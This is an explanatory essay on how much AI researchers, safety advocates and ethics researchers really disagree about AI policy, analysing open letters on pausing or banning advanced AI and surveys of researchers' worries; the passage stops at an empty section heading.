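# How much AI researchers and AI safety advocates disagree about policy

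## The groups, the apparent splits, and the kinds of disagreement

AI policy is the set of laws, standards and company rules that govern how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. For about ten years, people who argue over it have tended to describe one another as rival camps. In the usual picture, some researchers want to keep building the technology, safety advocates fear that people will lose control of it, ethics researchers object to the harm it already does, and optimists want the others to stop objecting. A legislator who believes this picture has to choose a camp, but if the camps mostly want the same laws for different reasons, the legislator can pass those laws without settling the argument. It therefore matters how much of the opposition is disagreement about what to do, and how much comes from differences in vocabulary or emphasis, or from mistaken ideas about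 what the other side thinks.

### Who the groups are

AI researchers are people who publish or work in machine learning and related fields, whatever their views on the dangers of AI. AI safety advocates argue in public for policies to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. AI ethics researchers study the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Technological optimists expect the benefits of AI to far outweigh the harms and want them soon; the most enthusiastic are called accelerationists. Some people fit none of these descriptions well, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did.

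The labels refer to a profession, a political position, a research subject and an attitude, so one person can fit several. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. Both men therefore belong to each group in any claim that "AI researchers" disagree with "AI safety advocates".

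Ethics and safety research also overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, 27% had written only on safety, and 22% only on ethics. The 51% is a generous count, since it would include a researcher with nine papers on fairness and a single safety keyword. Most co-authorships stayed within one field.

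### Three apparent splits

The best-known split is between a focus on present harms and a focus on future risks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes this as mostly a difference in emphasis. AI ethics deals with bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use, while AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control.

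Another split is between people who favor caution and people who favor speed. Häggström calls accelerationism a third pole, alongside ethics and safety, and says the tension between those two makes little sense without it. But views on speed fall along a scale. Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in every area) and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers in his sample chose "eventually, but not soon", and members of every professional group disagreed with each other.

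Safety advocates are divided among themselves. Some want to halt development of the most capable systems, either for a fixed period or until someone can show that continuing is safe. Others want development to continue under rules on testing, reporting and liability. Outsiders miss this difference partly because both positions seem cautious compared with accelerationism.

### How "near-term" and "long-term" became sides

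The vocabulary of the present-versus-future split has a history and has done some damage. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI far beyond human ability could pose an existential threat, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk helped make the idea famous. Many people in the field resented this. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who complained that superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) treated the "presentist" and "futurist" factions as established and proposed to reconcile them on the basis of their common interest in AI.

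Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the perceived gap between the two kinds of concern was a mistake. In their view, people worried about the distant future should care about present policy, because the research directions, rules and collaborations that form now could shape what happens later. They also argued that people worried about the present could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. This gives each side a reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't show that they want the same laws.

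Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the distinction itself. They found that it runs together four questions that have separate answers:

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further off?
- Certainty: does it deal with well-understood problems or speculative ones?
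- Extremity: does it consider harms of every size or put the very large ones first?

All four are matters of degree, and even careful writers mixed them. One definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone examined defined "near-term" issues by date (society faces them today) and "long-term" issues by technology (they arise when AI is much more advanced). Much work then doesn't fit neatly under either label. For example, if present-day algorithms irreversibly widen inequality, the capabilities are current but the impact is very long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own research roughly in this category.

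They saw a real tension between working on problems that are certain and working on problems that might be extreme, and they suspected that it drives much of the divide. The labels have since become outdated. Häggström points out that estimates of the time until AI reaches a decisive level of capability tended to run to decades in 2020 and 2021, but often ran to single-digit years by 2024. Calling such an event "long-term" invites confusion, and he proposes dropping the term.

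### Five kinds of disagreement

When two people clash over AI policy, they may be disagreeing about any of the following.

- Words. To one speaker a "long-term risk" is a danger that arrives late; to another it is a danger whose effects last. They can argue over whether mass surveillance is one while agreeing on everything that surveillance does.
- Facts and forecasts. Field asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. He had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the direction of the gap deserves more trust than its size.
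- Values. Does society owe more to people alive now than to people who will live later? Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that someone who puts the worst-off first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever the forecasts look like.
- Means. Two people can share the fear that an AI will acquire goals hostile to human welfare and still part ways over the remedy. One puts the effort into research on giving AI the right goals. The other, like a growing part of the safety community on Häggström's account, thinks that this is no longer enough and that progress in capabilities may need a brake.
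- Whom to trust. When a group of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference" and accused an elite of trying to entrench itself. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collect several reactions of this sort.

Different kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. A definition can end a dispute over words, and evidence may narrow a dispute over forecasts, but neither helps much when one side thinks the other is lying. Real disputes also mix these kinds. Bryson also called existential risk a fantasy, which is a claim about facts. The dispute over whether to favor braking or research may depend on forecasts of how hard the research will be.

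People also misidentify the kind of disagreement they are having. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as being about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now, which a better survey of arrival dates would not have settled.

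### A test for disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a procedure for finding out whether a dispute is about words. He starts from a puzzle of William James's, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

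Most contested words are harder to define than "going round", so Chalmers recommends a method that needs no definition, which he calls the method of elimination. It goes like this:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, and whose settlement would settle the original dispute between reasonable people, or at least part of it.
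3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had substance, and the parties can now argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was about the word.

Chalmers makes an exception for ideas so basic that no other words can express them. He suggests that "good" might express one in a language with no other moral terms, but he thinks such cases are rare. Whether a dispute is verbal or substantive also depends on who is having it, so two colleagues can have a verbal dispute over the same sentence that two others dispute substantively.

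For disputes about what something *is*, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Two people arguing over whether AGI will exist by 2030 could each be asked about AGI-1, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists (the meaning used in Field's survey), and AGI-2, AI that does most office work about as well as an ordinary employee. If both expect AGI-2 by 2030 and neither expects AGI-1, they were arguing only about what "AGI" means. If they still differ over AGI-1, they have a real disagreement about forecasts, and a far more precise one. Field notes that answers to expert surveys shift with the definition of AGI, so some of the spread in published forecasts probably comes from differing definitions.

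The claim that "AI safety is a distraction" is different, because at least two factual disputes remain even if nobody uses the term "AI safety". One is whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and the other is whether public attention to extinction takes attention and money away from work on bias and privacy. On the second, Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, cites two early studies. One found that attention to AI ethics rose by various measures after extinction risk filled the news in spring 2023, although too much else happened that year to attribute the rise to the news coverage. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems that AI ethics studies. Neither study is conclusive, but both provide some evidence against the claim that AI safety is a distraction.

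The method can also expose false agreement. Nearly everyone in AI safety and AI ethics would agree that "AI should be aligned with human values". But Roytburg and Miller report that safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property of a system that can be verified, while ethics researchers ask whose values the system serves. If both groups had to state their views without the word "aligned", they may no longer agree.

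People can't always set aside a dispute about words. Chalmers makes an exception for law, where the meaning of a term decides who has broken the rule. If a statute requires tests of every "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, then how legislators define the term more exactly determines which companies must pay for testing, so a disagreement about the definition is also about policy.

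### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Even if the test shows that the parties really disagree about values or about the next twenty years, they may still be able to support the same rule. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both vote for a speed limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in law agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without trying to settle fundamental principles, and how they move to something more particular when they get stuck on an abstraction.

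People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how to apply it. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech". In an example that Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes from Sunstein, people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

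Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They think it suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, and they believed AI met both conditions. They also feared that policymakers would come to treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. One of their examples is caution about publishing research that others could misuse, which some people want because they worry about fraud and misinformation, and others because they worry about the open development of very advanced systems. Another is military AI, on which people with both sorts of concern had already worked together for years. They also propose joint work against AI-made disinformation and against opaque systems that steer what citizens see and do.

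Agreements like these can be criticized as shallow, and Stix and Maas themselves supply much of the argument. Nobody has examined where the agreement ends, so nobody knows when it will break down. In the publication example, if detecting machine-made misinformation became cheap and reliable, one half of the coalition would lose much of its reason for restraint. The other half's reasons would be unaffected, and the two would discover this difference in the middle of a political fight. An early bargain can also end discussions that might have led both sides to a better policy.

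They also worry that an agreement may be too vague. An agreement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" hides the dispute and, unlike an agreement that certain products must pass specified safety tests, commits its supporters to nothing. Stix and Maas call this outcome the worst of both worlds. It uses Sunstein's abstract formula where a particular rule was needed, and by Chalmers's test much of the agreement would be verbal.

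Distrust is harder to overcome, because a pact requires people to work together. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms, and others have linked the warnings to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would join any shared assessment of the risks. They call the chance of a convenient truce on a few overlapping concerns, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses, "perhaps slim".

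## Writing a proposal precisely enough to accept or reject

To find out whether two groups disagree about policy, someone has to put a policy in front of them. "Should we pause AI?" is too loose for this, since two people can both answer yes and want different laws. A specified proposal fills in five parts:

- Who must act: one company, every company of a certain kind, or governments.
- Which systems the rule covers, and how to tell whether a given system is among them.
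- What the actors must do or stop doing.
- When the rule starts and what ends it.
- Who decides whether someone has broken the rule, and who enforces that decision.

The speed limit that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both vote for has all five parts. It binds drivers, covers motor vehicles on a particular road, sets a maximum speed, and applies from a fixed date until the council repeals it. The police and courts enforce it.

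### How "pause AI" becomes several policies

Someone who fills in the five parts of "pause AI" could end up with any of these:

1. Starting now, all the leading companies stop training models more powerful than today's best for six months.
2. Starting now, governments forbid that training until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to go on.
3. Companies carry on, but any company whose model passes a test of dangerous capability must stop training stronger ones.
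4. Companies may train what they like but may release nothing new until a regulator approves it.
5. One company stops by itself, whatever its rivals do.

A company that began an enormous training run tomorrow would break the first two rules but not the fourth. It would break the third only if one of its models had already passed the test.

People can also have good reasons to support one of these policies and oppose another. Max Tegmark, a physicist who does AI research at MIT, wrote a forum post titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. One commenter wanted a serious attempt at global coordination but thought that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. That person might vote for the second policy and would certainly vote against the fifth, so a yes or no to "a pause" would be misleading.

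A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post had polled that site's users on several options. Of 39 votes, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for pausing now in some form, 21% for pausing if a particular event or threshold came, and 31% for some other regulation. Thirty-nine volunteers on one website are poor evidence of how common each view is, but support for "a pause" among them is 26% if the term means only a pause now, and 60% if it also includes a permanent ban and a conditional pause.

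Two wordings of a proposal can mean the same thing when they are written and different things later. In March 2023 GPT-4 was widely thought to be the most powerful model in existence, so "train nothing stronger than GPT-4" and "train nothing stronger than the best existing model" were the same rule. Companies have since released many stronger models, so the GPT-4 limit would now forbid work that has been routine for years. A limit set at the best existing model would still affect only the few companies at the frontier.

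### What three public texts specify

Much of the public argument about AI policy refers back to three short texts. The first is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark. The second is the sentence on extinction risk that angered Joanna Bryson, which came out that May with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The third is a statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the institute's press release, gives the statement's full text.

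| Part | Letter, March 2023 | Sentence, May 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | All AI labs; governments if the labs can't agree quickly | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Which systems | Those "more powerful than GPT-4", with no measure of power | "AI" | "Superintelligence", which a preamble describes but the statement itself doesn't define |
| What they must do | Stop training them; write shared safety rules | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Not develop it |
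| Start and end | Immediately, for at least six months | None | No start date; ends with broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
| Who decides and enforces | Outside experts audit the safety rules; governments may impose a moratorium; no one has the job of verifying the pause | None | None |
| Signers | 27,565 people by 5 May 2023 | Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies | More than 50,000 people |

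The Future of Life Institute's open letter comes closest to a specified proposal, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) supplied some of the missing details. The amount of computation in a training run could serve as a proxy for a model's power, and the pause would not affect most AI research or any system already on the market. The institute also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, which left the end of the pause unclear. A company could resume after six months, or it could interpret "at least" six months to mean until the rules were ready.

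Josh Bernoff, who writes about business prose, complained that many of the letter's sentences describe what should happen without naming who should do it. One example is that AI research "should be refocused" on making existing systems safer, which every company, funder and government could take as advice to someone else.

The letter drew support from more than one camp. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, as well as Raja Chatila and Alan Winfield, professors who work on the ethics of robotics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recalls that he thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, though he signed both of the later texts. He complains that opponents have used it ever since to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted that pause. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical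 call to pause giant AI*, accepted several of the risks in the letter but rejected its threshold. He thought a limit at GPT-4 mainly held back OpenAI and gave its rivals, some of which employed signers, time to catch up.

The letter's list of signatures initially included fake ones from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said people had maliciously added names after someone shared the letter early, and it tightened its checks. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signers first saw it when asked to sign.

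The May 2023 sentence deliberately omits almost all of the five parts. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The aim, according to a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to open up discussion. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

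Meta's leaders did not. LeCun called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thought much of the alarm was more rhetoric than analysis. Both remarks appear in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Both critics were rejecting a claim about the world, since the sentence proposed no policy measure.

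Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice signed the 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 names and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Tegmark offered the statement to the chief executive of every frontier AI company in the United States, and none of them signed.

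Altman and Amodei had both signed the sentence on extinction two years earlier. The texts don't show that they had changed their minds since then or had never been sincere. Someone can rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and also believe that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, in which case the best defense may be for a careful company to build it first. Tegmark attributes roughly that view to the part of the safety community that rejects the later statement, though he doesn't report what the executives told him.

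Others did give reasons. An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post wanted thoughtful regulation but found the statement "vague, hard to operationalize". The employee also expected a prohibition to push companies and countries into developing AI in secret.

### Sorting one reply into measures and framing

The first paper in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote about the harms of large language models. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply to the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). A list of the measures in each text shows that the two sides do not want opposite laws, though the reply's scathing tone could easily suggest they do.

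| Measure | Letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to tell AI-made media from real media | Yes | Yes |
| Developers answer for the harm their systems do | Yes, through liability | Yes, through accountability for outputs |
| Developers carry the burden of making systems safe | Yes, for advanced AI | Yes |
| Companies disclose training data and model design | No | Yes |
| Protection against exploitative labor practices | No | Yes |
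| A say for the people whom AI affects most | No | Yes |
| A pause in training | Yes | No position |
| Tracking of advanced systems and large computing resources | Yes | No position |
| New regulators, outside audits and certification | Yes | No position |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No position |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Yes | Objection to the premise |

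The texts share three measures, but the four critics explicitly acknowledge only one, the labeling of AI-made media. The other two match more loosely. "Liability" might mean that an injured person can sue, while "accountability" might mean fines, so the overlap could shrink once somebody drafted the law. The two groups also agree that unelected technology executives shouldn't make these decisions, although the critics would also exclude academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

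Most of the reply is about framing. The four object to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They connect the letter to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future and which they consider a dangerous ideology. They reject the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build. They also object to a footnote that lists eugenics among technologies with only "potentially catastrophic" effects. An editor could meet nearly all of these objections by rewording the letter, without changing the pause or any other measure it proposes.

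Critics who say the letter ignores present harms are partly objecting to the measures it leaves out. They name the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The letter includes a measure on synthetic media, but none aimed at exploited workers or stolen data. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute called bias, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and denied that anyone had to choose between these problems and the risks of more powerful AI, but this added nothing to what the signers had asked for. To satisfy the critics on this point, the institute would have had to add measures but not remove any.

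The reply contains no direct objection to the pause. The closest it comes is the statement that the race toward larger systems isn't a fixed path on which the only choice is how fast to run, which suggests that the four thought the question of speed was beside the point. Mitchell criticized the measure itself in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. None of this shows how the four would have voted on a six-month pause with a clear threshold and no preamble.

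The framing dispute still matters, though. The four believe that talk of digital minds draws attention away from exploitation happening now, so in their view a text with acceptable measures could still do harm if it had the wrong preamble. That is a reason for them to refuse to sign the text, but a legislator can infer much less from it about whether they would oppose the law.

### The undefined words in the 2025 statement

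Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has challenged the wording of the 2025 statement more forcefully than any other critic. He debated Tegmark in late 2025 on "Superintelligence", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*.

Ball first argued that banning superintelligence would require a law that defines it. He described a system he expected to exist by about 2030 that would have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, would speed up many sciences, including AI research, and would be better at coding and legal reasoning than any human. He didn't think this system would be dangerous in the way Tegmark fears, but he thought many plausible definitions of superintelligence would ban it. In practice, he expected legislators to pick a model a couple of generations ahead and decide it was too scary.

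The institute's own definition of superintelligence varies. The statement's preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduces, describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin says "most" in the press release. If Ball's system remained poor at, say, persuasion or running a company, it might well be superintelligent by Hardin's description but not by the preamble's. Reporters widened the range of readings further. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the statement as a call to suspend work on AGI, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described it as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. A ban on such research could cover a large part of the field.

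Ball also objected to the condition for lifting the ban. He argued that scientists can't reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe by speculating, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one and study it under guard. Under a ban, only a group with special permission, perhaps a cartel of governments, could do that, and he considered such a monopoly dangerous in itself. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

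The condition about public support is no clearer. It could require a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and nobody has said in how many countries. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog doubted that any technology in history had met both conditions and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Mowshowitz read the same words as a narrow request. He argued that if superintelligence is as far off as the critics believe, no reasonable version of the ban would have much effect on AI development for years.

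Tegmark had two answers. The first was that the vagueness was deliberate. People demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor", and experts worked out the details once there was the political will to act. The second was that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. Useful tools would meet that standard, but nobody could yet show that superintelligence did, so it would have to wait.

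Ball replied that this was a licensing system, which he also objected to. He argued that the regulator would need very wide powers because AI is so general, and that established interests would use those powers to block useful systems, for example by requiring proof that a new model wouldn't put anyone out of work. He also said he wouldn't have reacted so strongly if the statement had been about which guarantees AI companies should have to give about their models, though he might not have signed that either.

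Tegmark's first answer is a fair defense of the statement as campaigning, though its predecessor's record is discouraging. The institute hoped its 2023 letter would channel political will, but according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. A deliberately vague text is also weak evidence of what people want, because we can't tell from a signature which law the signer supports. The second answer does describe a specific law, but not the one in the statement. Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the statement calls for a prohibition. Still, an hour or so of questions had turned a quarrel over an undefined word into a dispute people can vote on, about whether companies should need approval before they release powerful systems.

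### How vagueness and detail each mislead

People who want different things can sign the same vague text. Ishual, a pseudonymous campaigner for a ban on superintelligence, recalls in *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* that a policymaker found the sentence of May 2023 ambiguous because it didn't clearly signal that experts favor international cooperation. Ishual adds that it could even be read as experts asking for more money for their own work. In the debate, Tegmark said the signers of the 2025 statement also had very different motives. By his account, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried mainly about loss of control as a threat to national security. Conservatives such as Bannon disliked the prospect of workers depending on government handouts, and many religious leaders thought that building something like a god was an affront to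 human dignity.

When a rule is complete, people can support it for different reasons without causing problems, as the speed limit shows. This rule doesn't say when the ban would end, and supporters with different motives would probably choose different endings. Proof that people could control a superintelligence might satisfy the admiral, but it wouldn't address the workers' concerns, and a believer who objects to building a god at all may want the ban to last forever.

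Detailed texts fail in the opposite way, because each clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. One commenter on Tegmark's post had signed the 2023 sentence and would happily have signed the 2025 statement if it had stopped after the condition about scientific consensus. He objected to the second condition, "public buy-in", because he distrusts direct democracy, citing Brexit. Anyone counting signatures would class him as an opponent of a prohibition, although he objects only to one of the two conditions for ending it.

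A group that includes Ishual met the same trouble when it privately circulated a one-sentence call to ban superintelligence among people who had done research on AI safety. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* lists the reasons people gave for declining even though they agreed. Some found a term ambiguous or preferred their own wording. Others wanted the sentence to mention their particular concern or include a way to lift the ban. Some refused to support a "permanent" ban, although the sentence didn't mention permanence. The group gives no numbers, so it's unclear which reasons were common. But several of these researchers wanted more detail, and any detail added to persuade one of them might have put off another.

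For someone who is trying to measure disagreement, then, a list of signatures is a poor instrument in both directions. It works better to leave out the preamble, ask about each part of the proposal separately, and then try the whole rule on a few cases. For the 2025 statement, the cases might include these:

- Does the ban cover Ball's mathematician, coder and lawyer?
- May a company build a small version under guard in order to study whether it is safe?
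- If most scientists call the technology safe and 55% of voters still say no, does the ban stay?

Two signers who answer these questions differently want different laws. Someone who refused to sign but gives the same answers as a signer wants the same law and objects only to the text.

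## Asking researchers what they support, and how wording changes the answer

Surveys avoid some of the problems with signatures because they also count people who would have refused to sign. Since 2023, several teams have surveyed AI researchers, sometimes thousands at a time. They asked mostly about what researchers expect and what worries them, and much less about policy, so readers can easily mistake the results for support for or opposition to measures the surveys didn't ask about.

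Four surveys provide most of the evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports one that the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at leading AI conferences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another, which their team at University College London ran. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes those results in detail. The fourth is Field's survey of 111 experts.

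| Survey | When people answered | Whom the team invited | Answers analyzed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | More than 20,000 authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| London, in O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 19,874 authors at the same five conferences and journal | 1,580 | 10% |
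| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one large conference | 111 | 10% |

The London team's 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the questionnaire; 5.3% finished it. The team also invited social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use AI tools, so its "AI researchers" are a somewhat broader group than those in the AI Impacts surveys. Both samples probably include few people who build frontier models. About 77% of the London respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the AI Impacts team thinks its own sample has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants.

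### Why 3.4% and 5% are compatible

O'Donovan's team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or job losses (7.1%).

Grace's team asked people to suppose machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and over a third of respondents gave it 10% or more.

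The London question measures priority and the AI Impacts question measures probability, so the results can both be true even though they easily sound contradictory. Karanam, in an article about the London survey titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the headline question with "Our survey suggests not". But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and sees misinformation spreading already can consistently put misinformation first. Another might put the chance at 1% and still name extinction as the greatest worry, because everyone would die.

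The London survey asked researchers an open question about their single greatest worry and also gave them a list of possible harms to choose from. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% selected misinformation and fake news from the list, but misinformation appeared in only 8.8% of the answers to the open question. Since many researchers were concerned about misinformation without naming it as their greatest worry, the 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't show that the other 96.6% dismiss it.

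The AI Impacts surveys come close to asking the same people both questions. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 83% of respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Like the London researchers, they worried more about false information, but in the same survey they still gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power.

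The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. It used separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category predicted that humans would eventually lose their power as AI systems became more capable, an outcome the AI Impacts question groups with extinction. The five categories add up to 12%, but the share of answers that fall into at least one of them is probably a little lower, because one answer could be placed in as many as three.

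A legislator can't tell from either number what researchers would support, because people can support protections against risks that aren't their main worry. If you ask homeowners what worries them most about their house, many will mention the roof or the mortgage and few will mention fire, but that doesn't mean they want to repeal the fire code.

### How the two teams argue about method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the 2023 AI Impacts survey undermines its value. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and doesn't accommodate people who think about risk in other terms. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

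Grace and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, that specialists often forecast badly, and that nobody should treat the results as a reliable guide to the truth. But they argue that decisions about AI require guesses about the future anyway, and that people who know the technology are well placed to make educated ones. To show how wording affects answers, they gave different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups.

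The complaint about special access has some merit for the extinction question. The complaint about other kinds of risk is weaker, because the same survey asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and false information ranked highest, at 86%. Respondents also expressed a lot of uncertainty. About 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

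An open question avoids suggesting answers, but someone must decide how to group the responses, and a person's top worry doesn't show how strongly they feel about anything else. O'Donovan's team takes its 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's term for AI that changes society gradually. The finding is evidence against the view that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It can't show whether they expect gradual change, because the question was about their worries, not how the technology will develop.

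The two surveys found fairly similar general attitudes to AI. In the London survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw a rough balance and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. O'Donovan's team also cites a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Many researchers are therefore both optimists and worriers, so these are poor names for opposing camps.

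### How far wording and sampling move a number

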